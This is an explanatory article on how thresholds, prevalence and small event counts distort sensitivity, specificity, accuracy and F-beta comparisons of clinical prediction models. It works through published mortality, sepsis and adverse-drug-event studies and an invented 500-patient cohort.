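# How sensitivity and specificity can mislead when comparing prediction models on small clinical datasets with rare events

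## Risk scores, thresholds and the four outcomes of a prediction

A clinical prediction model uses information about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to calculate a risk score. The higher the score, the more likely the patient is to have a certain outcome, such as sepsis, transfer to intensive care or death in hospital. Statisticians call the outcome the event, and a patient who has it a case. Some models are point scores that a doctor can add up by hand, while others are machine-learning programs trained on hospital records. Because doctors must decide whether to act, most users use a threshold to classify patients as high risk if their score is at or above it, and low risk otherwise.

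Studies that compare models usually report sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of patients with the event whom the model classifies as high risk. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it classifies as low risk. Both depend on the threshold as well as the model, so two models can differ on these measures simply because their thresholds differ. If few patients had the event, a difference may also be due to chance.

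A recent comparison from Ho Chi Minh City has both difficulties. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, followed 572 patients, of whom 53 died in hospital. They trained six machine-learning models on three quarters of the patients and tested them on the other 143, of whom 13 died. They compared these models with the GWTG-HF score, an established point score that needs only age, blood pressure, heart rate and a few other items. Their leading machine-learning model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The proportions below are from the paper, and the counts are calculated from them.

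| | GWTG-HF score | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.923 (12 of 13 deaths) | 0.846 (11 of 13 deaths) |
| Specificity | 0.677 (88 of 130 survivors) | 0.708 (92 of 130 survivors) |

The point score caught one more death than the forest and raised four more false alarms, so a reader who thinks a missed death is worse than four false alarms will prefer it. But these counts depend on the cut-offs the team chose, which were 45 points for the score and a predicted risk of 0.29 for the forest. A lower cut-off for the forest would have kept its 11 deaths in the high-risk group and might have added a twelfth, probably with more false alarms. The forest had the higher AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients and needs no threshold, but the difference (0.846 versus 0.817) was also well within chance (p = 0.71).

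### The two-by-two table

Once there is a threshold, every patient falls into one of four groups.

| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Low risk | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these four counts:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
- Positive predictive value, or precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of high-risk patients who have the event
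- Negative predictive value = TN / (TN + FN), the share of low-risk patients who do not have it
- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / all patients, the share of patients in the dataset who have the event

In the Vietnamese test set, the GWTG-HF score gave 12 true positives, 42 false positives, 1 false negative and 88 true negatives. Of the 54 patients above the cut-off, 12 died, so the positive predictive value was 12/54, or 0.22.

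Sensitivity and specificity each use one column of the table, and the predictive values each use one row. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the outcome, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction. A doctor whose patient has been classified as high-risk therefore needs the positive predictive value.

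### What moving the threshold does

Suppose a hospital lowers its threshold from a predicted risk of 10% to 5%. Everyone already in the high-risk group stays there, and patients with risks between 5% and 10% join them. The number of true positives rises if any of the added patients are cases, and otherwise stays the same. The total number of cases, which is the denominator of sensitivity, does not change, so sensitivity also rises or stays the same. Similarly, the number of false positives rises or stays the same, so specificity falls or stays the same. Positive predictive value can rise or fall, depending on the mix of cases and non-cases among the added patients.

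A model's operating point is its sensitivity and specificity at one threshold. A single model has many operating points, which together form its ROC curve, and they can lie far apart. Karim, Kim and Jeong (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, predicted death in hospital from vital signs in the first 24 hours of intensive care. They tested their models on 10,320 patients, of whom 1,068 died. One model used XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each reduces the errors of those before it. Another used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability.

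| Model and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 0.50 | 0.651 | 0.686 |
| XGBoost, 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.990 |
| XGBoost, 0.20 | 0.434 | 0.899 |
| XGBoost, 0.10 | 0.728 | 0.727 |

At the default threshold of 0.50, logistic regression appears to be seven times as sensitive as XGBoost. At a threshold of 0.10, XGBoost has higher sensitivity and higher specificity than logistic regression has at 0.50. The XGBoost model itself is the same in the last three rows.

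The criterion that researchers use to pick the threshold can have the same effect. Kauffman, Lazarević and colleagues (2026), in *A novel use of AI for prediction of clinical deterioration*, reported each of their models at two thresholds, one that maximised F1, an average of precision and recall, and one that maximised F2, which gives recall more weight. For their best model, the F1 threshold of 0.65 gave a recall of 0.54 and a precision of 0.79, while the F2 threshold of 0.40 gave a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.47. A reader who saw these results under different model names would probably think they came from two quite different models. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter". The default threshold of 0.5 suits few clinical problems because, according to the book, it is appropriate when the two classes are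 about equally common and the two errors about equally serious.

### Discrimination, calibration and an invented cohort

A model's performance at any threshold depends on two properties of its scores, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients with the event above those without it. The AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed event rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. A model may have one property without the other. For example, the random forest that Hoang and colleagues tested had the highest AUROC of their models, but its predicted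 risks were too high on average.

This section uses an invented cohort because with real data nobody knows for certain which of two models is better, so it is hard to tell when a comparison has gone wrong. The cohort has 500 patients, of whom 25 (5%) have the event (cases) and 475 do not (non-cases). Models A and B both score every patient. Among the non-cases, the scores of both models follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among the cases, the standard deviation is also 1, but the mean is 1.0 for model A and only 0.3 for model B.

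If d is the distance between the two means, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 0.76 for A and 0.58 for B. A has the higher sensitivity at any given specificity, so it is the better model by construction.

Both models also give calibrated risks. Without a score, the odds of the event are 25 to 475, or 1 to 19. By Bayes' theorem, a score of s multiplies those odds by exp(ds − d²/2), which is the height of the cases' bell curve at s divided by the height of the non-cases' curve. The log odds of the event are then s − 3.44 for model A and 0.3s − 2.99 for model B. Because B separates the groups so poorly, its risks vary little. Nine in ten non-cases get a risk between 3% and 8% under model B, compared with 0.6% to 14% under model A.

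The table gives the results to expect from model A at three thresholds, in whole patients.

| Threshold (risk) | TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 21 | 4 | 243 | 232 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 17 | 8 | 147 | 328 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 10 | 15 | 50 | 425 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

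Between the top row and the bottom one, the model loses 11 of the 21 cases it had found and sheds 193 false alarms.

### Accuracy and predictive values when events are rare

Accuracy, in the last column, is the share of patients the model classifies correctly. It rises with the threshold, and at 20% it would reach 0.94, even though only 4 of the 25 cases would be in the high-risk group. At 50%, model A would be expected to classify nobody in this cohort as high risk, and its accuracy would be 0.95. Classifying every patient as low risk without a model gives the same accuracy, because the accuracy of that rule is 1 minus the prevalence.

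Weiss notes in *Mining with Rarity* that when two classes are in a ratio of 90 to 10, performance on the common class counts nine times as much towards accuracy as performance on the rare one. In the invented cohort, it counts 19 times as much. The XGBoost model of Karim and colleagues had an accuracy of 0.897 at the 0.50 threshold, but it classified 9,258 patients correctly, only six more than a rule that predicts no deaths. All seven models in the Vietnamese study were less accurate than such a rule, with accuracies from 0.545 to 0.741 against 0.909. This doesn't count against the models, because the team deliberately set the thresholds to catch deaths and accepted the false alarms.

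Specificity can mislead in a similar way. At the 10% threshold, model A has a specificity of 0.89, so it wrongly flags only about one non-case in nine. But there are 19 non-cases for every case, and one in nine of them makes 50 false alarms, against 10 true ones. The general relation, with p for prevalence, is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

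If half the patients had the event, the same operating point would give a positive predictive value of 0.79 instead of 0.17.

At lower prevalence, false alarms can far outnumber true ones. *Towards actionable hypotension prediction* (2025) describes models that predict when intensive-care staff will start catecholamines, drugs that raise blood pressure. The event's prevalence was 0.20% in the main model's data. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.79, the positive predictive value was 0.0065, or roughly 150 false alarms for each true one. A lower threshold raised the sensitivity to 0.92 but cut the specificity to 0.48, which meant about 280 false alarms for each true one. The negative predictive value was high throughout. It was 0.9995 at a threshold with a sensitivity of 0.85, but calling everyone low risk would already have given 0.998.

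Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, does not remove the problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for spotting early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that it can overstate how useful a system is. Even a low false-positive rate can produce more alarms than a clinic could handle.

### Rare events, few events and unequal costs

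Discussions of "imbalanced data" often mix up three problems: a low proportion of cases, a low number of cases, and errors that cause different amounts of harm.

Weiss distinguished a class's share of a dataset from its number of cases by asking whether a class that makes up 1% of a dataset with ten million entries is still rare. The same difference appears in the two hospital mortality studies. Deaths made up 9% of the Vietnamese test set and 10% of the intensive-care one, but there were 13 deaths in the first and 1,068 in the second. Reclassifying a single death therefore changes the sensitivity by almost 8 percentage points in the Vietnamese data and by less than a tenth of a point in the intensive-care data.

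In *Machine learning for Alzheimer's disease progression under extreme class imbalance*, Akinwumi, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared logistic regression with XGBoost on data from 2,423 people, with 13 events. At thresholds that maximised F1, logistic regression found four of the 13 events and XGBoost found three, although XGBoost had a much higher AUROC (0.912 against 0.787). The gap in sensitivity reflects a difference of only one event, and the researchers call such threshold-dependent figures unstable.

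One kind of error can do much more harm than the other even when the event is common. Van Calster and colleagues work through a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, in a dataset where 434 of 894 women, nearly half, had a malignant tumour. The commonly recommended threshold is 10%, because missing a cancer does far more harm than an unnecessarily extensive operation. This threshold means accepting up to nine such operations for each malignant tumour that surgeons treat properly. At 10%, the model flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones. Van Calster and colleagues warn against using class imbalance to judge how harmful each kind of error is.

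How much each kind of error matters also depends on who is judging. *Interpreting diagnostic accuracy studies for patient care* notes that a body paying for healthcare may mind extra false positives more than patients or doctors do, and that nobody can say which of two tests is better without weighing the two kinds of error. Comparing the heart-failure models therefore requires deciding how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed death, and the prevalence of death does not determine that number.

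Thresholds can also confuse comparisons when the outcome is common. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Preoperative risk stratification for postoperative inflammatory–nutritional deterioration after colorectal cancer surgery*, studied an outcome that 42% of patients had. Their random forest had a sensitivity of 0.809 and a specificity of 0.536, while TabICLv2, a pretrained model for tabular data, had 0.579 and 0.826. The researchers attributed the forest's higher sensitivity to its threshold and did not count it as evidence of a better model.

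These problems therefore need separate remedies. If the invented cohort were ten times as large, with 250 events among 5,000 patients, one case would change the sensitivity by 0.4 percentage points instead of 4. But the positive predictive value of model A at the 10% threshold would still be about 0.17, and somebody would still have to decide whether ten true alarms justified fifty false ones.

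## How maximising F-beta sets the threshold

Many research teams calculate a summary score at every possible threshold and choose the threshold with the highest score. When events are rare, that score is often F1 or F2, as it was for Kauffman and colleagues. Teams can use either score without stating how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed case. But every threshold implies such a number, and when a team maximises F-beta, the number follows from the formula.

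### F-beta in counts

F-beta is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall:

1/F = [1/(1 + β²)] × (1/precision) + [β²/(1 + β²)] × (1/recall).

A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of its two values, so high precision cannot make up for recall near zero. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, while F2 gives recall four fifths of the weight.

A model flags the patients it classifies as high risk. Writing precision and recall in terms of counts gives the form that Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012), in *Optimizing F-Measures*, use:

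F-beta = (1 + β²) × TP / (β² × cases + flagged patients).

F1 equals 2 × TP / (cases + flagged patients). At the 10% threshold, model A flags 60 patients in the invented cohort, 10 of them cases. Its F1 is therefore 20/85, or 0.24, and its F2 is 50/160, or 0.31. At the 5% threshold it flags 164 patients, 17 of them cases. F1 falls to 0.18 but F2 rises slightly to 0.32, so which threshold is better depends on the score used.

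### Why the best threshold is a fraction of the best score

Suppose a team flags patients one at a time, starting with the highest risk, and the next patient in line has risk p. Flagging this patient adds 1 to the number of flagged patients and, on average, p to the number of true positives. The numerator of F-beta therefore grows by (1 + β²)p and the denominator by 1. This works like a batting average, which goes up only when the new result is better than the average so far. F-beta rises if (1 + β²)p is larger than the current F, which means

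p > F / (1 + β²).

The team should continue as long as this holds and then stop. Going further cannot help later on. If a patient's (1 + β²)p is below F, adding that patient pulls F down towards (1 + β²)p but never below it, and everyone further down the list has the same risk or a lower one. So there is a single peak, and at the peak

best threshold = maximum F-beta / (1 + β²).

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved this for F1, where the best threshold is half the best F1. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (Chzhen, 2019) extended the result to any beta. Ye and colleagues proved that no other way of classifying patients beats a threshold on the true risk, because for any number of patients flagged, those with the highest risks include the most cases on average.

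The rule is based on expected counts, so in a small dataset the threshold with the highest observed F-beta can differ noticeably from the theoretical one. The rule also requires calibrated risks. A model whose scores rank patients correctly but are too high or too low can still reach the same maximum F-beta, as Ye and colleagues showed, but at a different threshold.

Since F-beta cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed 1/(1 + β²), which is 0.5 for F1 and 0.2 for F2. Kauffman and colleagues' thresholds, 0.65 for F1 and 0.40 for F2, both exceed these limits. Their precision and recall correspond to an F1 of 0.64 and an F2 of 0.71, so the thresholds would have been about 0.32 and 0.14 if the predicted risks had been calibrated. The model's scores were therefore probably well above the true risks.

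### Model A under F1 and F2

Model A's highest F1 in the invented cohort is 0.24, so its F1 threshold is half that, 0.12. Its highest F2 is 0.34, so its F2 threshold is a fifth of that, 0.067.

| | F1 threshold | F2 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.12 | 0.067 |
| Cases found (of 25) | 8 | 14 |
| False alarms (of 475) | 35 | 98 |
| Sensitivity | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.93 | 0.79 |

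The sensitivities and specificities here are the values before rounding to whole patients. The model is the same in both columns, but with the F2 threshold it finds nearly twice as many cases and raises almost three times as many false alarms.

Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, give a similar example with simulated data. They fitted one logistic regression to 10,000 observations, 3,000 of them positive, and applied three thresholds: 0.244, 0.436 and 0.636. The lowest threshold gave the best F1.5, the highest gave the best F0.5, and the middle one gave the best Matthews correlation coefficient, another summary of the two-by-two table. The lowest threshold also fits the rule, since the best F1.5 in a larger sample from the same distributions was 0.794, and dividing that by 1 + 1.5² gives 0.244.

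### How the quality of the model changes the cost of a false alarm

If a missed case does harm a and a false alarm does harm b, the total expected harm is lowest when doctors act on every risk above b/(a + b). Tasche (2016) sets out this standard result in *Does quantification without adjustments work?* Conversely, someone who uses a threshold t is acting as if one missed case were as bad as (1 − t)/t false alarms. For model A, that is about 7 false alarms at the F1 threshold and about 14 at the F2 threshold.

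Under F-beta, this number depends on the maximum score, and therefore on how good the model is. With fixed costs, it would be the same for every model, a difference that Lipton and colleagues point out. The size of the effect can be calculated from likelihood-ratio thresholds that Holzmann and Klar published for F1, using scores that follow two bell curves of equal width, as in the invented cohort. The prevalence below is 10%.

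| Distance between the means | AUROC | F1 threshold (risk) | False alarms equal to one missed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 4.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 3.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 2.3 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 1.4 |

As the model improves, the threshold rises and a missed case counts for less, even though the patients, the treatment and the harm from untreated sepsis are unchanged. Model B is weaker than model A, so its F1 threshold is lower in the same cohort. Comparing the models at their F1 thresholds therefore values missed cases differently for each model.

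### How the other patients change the threshold

The decision about one patient also depends on who else is in the dataset. Lipton and colleagues give the example of someone with a predicted risk of 0.1. If this is the highest risk in the dataset, maximising F1 means flagging that person. If the dataset is large and everyone else has a risk of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same person is not flagged.

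Chzhen's version of the theorem explains why. At the best threshold t, the flagged patients' risks exceed t by a total of β² × t × the expected number of cases. In the invented cohort, model A flags 43 patients under F1, and their risks exceed 0.12 by a total of 3.0, which is 0.12 × 25. Adding or removing other patients changes these totals and so moves t. The calculation uses only predicted risks and the expected number of cases, so Chzhen could estimate the threshold from people whose outcomes were unknown.

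Prevalence affects the threshold in the same way. In the next table, model A's two bell curves stay the same and only the share of patients who have the event changes. The 5% row is the invented cohort, and the other rows come from Holzmann and Klar's figures, with their thresholds converted to risks.

| Prevalence | F1 threshold (risk) | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms equal to one missed case |
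|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 5 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 7 |
| 1% | 0.047 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 0.010 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 99 |

The threshold falls as the event becomes rarer, but more slowly than the prevalence does. It is 1.7 times the average risk at a prevalence of 10%, and ten times at 0.1%. As a result, a smaller share of cases have a predicted risk high enough to reach it. In a dataset with 25 cases among 25,000 patients, a model as good as model A would find about one of the 25 cases.

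Holzmann and Klar proved that for scores like these, the sensitivity at the best F-beta threshold approaches zero as the prevalence does. They regard this as a failure and propose a modified F-score with an extra parameter that limits the effect. In their simulations, which used a better model (a distance of 2 between the groups), reducing the prevalence from 30% to 1% cut the sensitivity from 0.87 to 0.43 under F1.5, but only from 0.87 to 0.76 under the modified score. In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, Nikolopoulos (2025) reports similar drift in simulations of financial risks with probabilities from one in a hundred to one in a million.

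Falling sensitivity isn't necessarily a mistake. If the harm done by each type of error is constant, the risk threshold should be constant too, and sensitivity then falls even faster. With the threshold fixed at 0.17, model A would detect fewer than one case in a hundred at a prevalence of 1%, compared with 14 in a hundred under F1. Nikolopoulos replies to this objection that in fields such as banking supervision, a missed event does more harm the rarer it is. That may be true of bank failures, but it is harder to believe of sepsis, where a missed case harms the patient about equally whether the hospital has many cases or few. A stronger objection to F1 is that the last column of the table varies from 5 to 99 even though nobody decided that it should.

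### A model that knows nothing

Suppose a model gives every patient in the invented cohort the same risk of 5%. The model is perfectly calibrated but can't tell patients apart. If the team flags c patients at random, it can expect 0.05c true positives, and F1 is 0.1c/(25 + c). This rises as c grows, so F1 is highest when the team flags all 500 patients, which gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

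Lipton and colleagues proved that this happens at any prevalence. The threshold rule gives the same answer for every beta. When everyone is flagged, the threshold (F-beta divided by 1 + β²) equals prevalence/(1 + β² × prevalence). This is always below the prevalence, so every patient is above the threshold. In the invented cohort, the threshold is 0.048 for F1 and 0.042 for F2.

Lipton and colleagues saw the practical consequences in software that assigns subject headings to medical articles from a list of 26,853. If the software loses the information that predicts a rare heading, maximising the average F1 over all headings makes it assign that heading frequently. This is hard to see in the average, because F1 for a rare heading is close to zero whether the software assigns it to every article or to none.

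The useless model also gives the lower limit for the threshold. Any calibrated model can match the useless model's F1 by flagging everyone, so in the invented cohort its F1 threshold lies between 0.048 and 0.5. One missed case therefore counts as much as 20 false alarms at the lower limit and 1 at the upper limit. For F2, the corresponding numbers are 23 and 4. These ranges overlap so much that the quality of the model can affect the weight of a missed case more than the choice between F1 and F2 does.

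### The Youden index and the Matthews correlation

The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Flagging one more patient with risk p adds, on average, p/cases to the sensitivity and subtracts (1 − p)/non-cases from the specificity. The index therefore rises if p/(1 − p) is greater than cases/non-cases, which means p is greater than the prevalence. For calibrated risks, the best threshold is therefore the prevalence. According to *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* (2018), Menon and colleagues showed this in 2013 for the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is highest at the same threshold.

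The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the classification and the outcome when both are coded as 0 or 1. It uses all four cells of the two-by-two table. The threshold that maximises it has no such simple formula, but a numerical search for model A gives about 0.10.

| Criterion for model A | Threshold | Cases found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms equal to one missed case |
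|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.12 | 8 | 35 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 7 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.10 | 10 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 9 |
| F2 | 0.067 | 14 | 98 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 14 |
| Youden index | 0.05 | 17 | 147 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 19 |

The Youden index has an advantage over F-beta for comparing models, because maximising it gives two calibrated models the same threshold on the same patients, however good or bad the models are. But that threshold depends on prevalence. One missed case counts as much as 19 false alarms in the invented cohort, and would count as much as 99 if 1% of patients had the event. The threshold that maximises the Matthews correlation depends on both the model and the prevalence. In Holzmann and Klar's simulations, sensitivity at that threshold fell from 0.77 at a prevalence of 30% to 0.32 at 1%.

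### Objections to F-beta and its defence

Some statisticians object to the score itself as well as to the thresholds it produces. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F∗: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, note that precision is a probability among flagged patients and recall is a probability among cases, so an average of the two is not the probability of anything. Sumpter (2026), in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, reports that Hand and Christen had earlier shown that F1 is also an ordinary weighted average of precision and recall, with weights that depend on the classifier. The weight on recall is cases/(cases + flagged patients), so it falls as a model flags more patients. For model A, it is 37% at the F1 threshold and 13% at the 5% threshold.

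Hand and colleagues replace F1 with F∗, which is F1/(2 − F1), to make the score easier to interpret. F∗ is the share of patients who are both flagged and cases, among all those who are either. At model A's F1 threshold, 60 patients are flagged, cases or both, and 8 are both, so F∗ is about 0.13. F∗ always ranks models and thresholds in the same order as F1, so it doesn't change which threshold is best, but it makes the problem with how F1 weights errors easier to see. The theorem of Lipton and colleagues implies that at the best F1 threshold, F∗ equals the weight given to a false alarm as a fraction of the weight given to a missed case. There is no clinical reason why this relative weight should depend on how well the model identifies cases.

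Another objection is that F-beta ignores true negatives. Hand and colleagues say this suits some tasks, but that correctly classifying both groups can be important in medical diagnosis. The objection is weaker within a single cohort, because the number of non-cases is fixed and each extra false positive means one fewer true negative. It matters more when the datasets differ. If a hospital added 5,000 healthy patients and the model flagged none of them, its specificity would rise but its F1 would stay the same. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, goes further than Hand and colleagues, calling the F-measure "based on a mistake" and unsuitable in most contexts.

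The best defence of F-beta is that it ignores true negatives by design. It comes from information retrieval, where someone searches a large collection for relevant documents. The number of irrelevant documents that the search leaves out can be enormous and doesn't show how useful the results are. Hand and colleagues give fraud detection and linking records between databases as similar cases. Searching hospital notes for mentions of a side effect is closer to information retrieval than to diagnosis.

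Sumpter defends the F1 threshold differently, by showing that it is close to the threshold that maximises precision times recall. This product is the probability that a randomly chosen case is flagged and a randomly chosen flagged patient is a case. But as Sumpter says, the two thresholds are close only when precision and recall are similar. With weak models and rare events, precision and recall may differ. For model A, the product is highest at a threshold of about 0.058, which is much closer to the Youden threshold than to the F1 threshold. At 0.058, the model finds 16 cases and raises 122 false alarms.

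Users of F-beta can also choose beta to express a preference for recall. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, show that every F-beta ranks classifiers consistently, which the simple average of precision and recall does not. However, the strength of the preference depends on the data. From their results, F-beta puts classifiers tested on the same patients in the same order as

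sensitivity / (false-positive rate + β² × prevalence/(1 − prevalence)).

In the invented cohort, the beta term is 0.05 for F1 and 0.21 for F2. At a prevalence of 0.1% it would be 0.001 and 0.004, which makes almost no difference unless the false-positive rate is also tiny. As the event gets rarer, every F-beta eventually ranks classifiers by precision alone. But among 16 entries in a medical imaging contest, Piérard and colleagues found that any beta above about 1.5 gave the same ranking as recall alone, and that the ranking midway between precision and recall needed a beta of 0.43. So a team that chooses F2 shows that it cares more about recall than precision, but not how much more in terms that apply to another hospital.

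### Finding adverse drug events in Dutch hospital notes

In *Detection of Adverse Drug Events in Dutch clinical free text documents*, Murphy, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found the thresholds that gave the highest F1 and the highest F2 on validation data, then applied them to test data. Doctors often record harm from medicines only in free text, and the team wanted software that could pick out these notes for pharmacists to check. They trained five language models on 102 intensive-care notes. For each pair of a drug and a disorder that appeared close together in a note, the models predicted whether the doctor was describing an adverse drug event. Only 0.64% of the pairs were such events.

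Doctors may mention the same event several times in one note, so the team counted an event as found if the software picked up at least one mention. The best model, MedRoBERTa.nl, which its developers had trained on Dutch hospital records, found 37% of events with the F1 threshold and 60% with the F2 one. The other four models also found more events under F2. BERTje was ahead of NuNER under F1 (36% versus 31%) but behind it under F2 (49% versus 52%), although these gaps are small compared with the variation between test runs. The threshold may not explain the whole increase, because the team also used F2 to select among trained versions of each model.

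Murphy and colleagues also tested the models on 100 discharge letters from two other hospitals, 36 of which described an adverse drug event. For MedRoBERTa.nl they reported these results:

| | F1 threshold | F2 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.794 | 0.736 |
| Recall | 0.674 | 0.736 |
| Specificity | 0.959 | 0.806 |

The abstract's conclusion that the model detected 67% to 74% of the letters with an event doesn't fit the reported precision. If the model had found 67% of the 36 letters with an event and raised false alarms on only 4% of the other 64, its precision would have been about 0.90, not 0.794. The numbers would fit if the reported precision and recall are averages over the two classes, letters with and without an event. "Recall" is then the average of sensitivity and specificity, and the actual sensitivity can be calculated from it.

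| Recalculated from the reported averages | F1 threshold | F2 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with an event found (of 36) | about 14 | about 24 |
| False alarms (of 64) | about 3 | about 12 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Precision for letters with an event | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The difference between the two thresholds is therefore much larger than the reported recall suggests. The averaging would also explain why, on a separate set of intensive-care notes, the recall of MedRoBERTa.nl was slightly lower with the F2 threshold than with the F1 threshold (0.620 versus 0.627), which surprised Murphy and colleagues. Lowering a model's threshold cannot reduce its sensitivity. Specificity fell from 0.83 to 0.45, so if the reported recall is again an average, sensitivity rose from about 0.43 to 0.79.

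Murphy and colleagues recommend F2 for setting the threshold when it is important not to miss events. This is reasonable for their purpose, since a false alarm only means that a pharmacist reads one more letter. On the discharge letters, the F2 threshold found about ten more events than the F1 threshold and raised about ten more false alarms. It even gave a better F1, about 0.66 compared with 0.53. The team had tuned the F1 threshold on word pairs, fewer than 1 in 100 of which were events, and then used it on letters, 36 in 100 of which contained one.

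## Comparing two models at two different thresholds

Suppose a team tests models A and B on the invented cohort, gives each model the threshold that maximises its F2, and reports a sensitivity of 0.57 for A and 0.73 for B. A reader might then reason as follows:

1. The team set both thresholds by the same criterion, so the comparison is fair.
2. At those thresholds, B has the higher sensitivity.
3. Therefore B is better at finding cases.

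The conclusion is false, because A has the higher sensitivity at every specificity. The reported sensitivities are correct, but the reader misinterprets "fair". Both models went through the same procedure but ended up with different thresholds and different numbers of false alarms. Maximising F-beta gives a weaker model a lower threshold, so B's threshold is a predicted risk of 0.044 and A's is 0.067. B therefore flags 312 of the 500 patients, and A flags 112.

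| | Threshold | Cases found (of 25) | False alarms (of 475) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at its F2 threshold | 0.067 | 14 | 98 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| B at its F2 threshold | 0.044 | 18 | 294 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| B at A's specificity | 0.060 | 8 | 98 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| A at B's sensitivity | 0.045 | 18 | 164 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Model B looked more sensitive than model A only because its threshold was lower. If B's threshold were raised until it produced as many false alarms as A, it would find about 8 cases instead of 18. If A's threshold were lowered until it found as many cases as B, it would produce 164 false alarms, compared with B's 294.

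A also scores higher on the team's own criterion, with an F2 of 0.34 against 0.22. But setting the thresholds by F2 and then comparing the models on sensitivity alone can mislead. The next table makes this comparison for four calibrated models on the same cohort. The model with no information gives everyone a risk of 5%, and the strong model separates cases from non-cases twice as widely as A does.

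| Model | AUROC | F2 threshold | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.50 | 0.042 | 1.00 | 475 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.044 | 0.73 | 294 |
| A | 0.76 | 0.067 | 0.57 | 98 |
| Strong model | 0.92 | 0.116 | 0.71 | 34 |

Ranking by sensitivity puts the useless model first and B ahead of the strong model, even though the strong model finds about as many cases as B with roughly a ninth of the false alarms.

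### What one operating point per model can establish

If one model has both higher sensitivity and higher specificity, it is better at that operating point, at least on those patients. Changing the other model's threshold cannot make it match the first on both measures, because no change raises both at once.

But a model with higher sensitivity and specificity at one threshold can still do worse at others. *Machine learning prediction of 1-year thrombosis risk in membranous nephropathy* compared several models for predicting blood clots in patients with a kidney disease. On the validation data, AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, had a sensitivity of 0.700 and a specificity of 0.745, while glmnet, a regression model, had 0.667 and 0.717. The published figures fit a group of 214 patients with 30 cases, in which AdaBoost found 21 cases with 47 false alarms and glmnet found 20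 with 52. Yet glmnet had the higher AUROC, 0.816 against 0.803, so it must have done better than AdaBoost at some other thresholds.

More often, each model is better on one measure, as A and B are at their F2 thresholds. The choice between the two operating points then depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. B finds 4 more cases than A but raises 196 more false alarms, or about 50 for each extra case, which few hospitals would accept for most conditions. The ratio was much lower in the study of bowel surgery by Zhang and colleagues. Their random forest, with a threshold of 0.361, found 35 more cases than TabICLv2 did with a threshold of 0.525 (123 versus 88 of 152) and raised 60 more false alarms, or fewer than two for each extra case. The forest's results are therefore preferable if a missed case is at least twice as bad as a false alarm.

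That still doesn't make the forest the better model. TabICLv2 had a slightly higher AUROC (0.753 versus 0.737), and with a lower threshold it might have found the same 123 cases with fewer false alarms. Only its full curve could show whether it would have. Published papers often don't weigh true alarms against false ones either. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of models that predict sepsis and related complications after abdominal surgery, and only seven included such an analysis.

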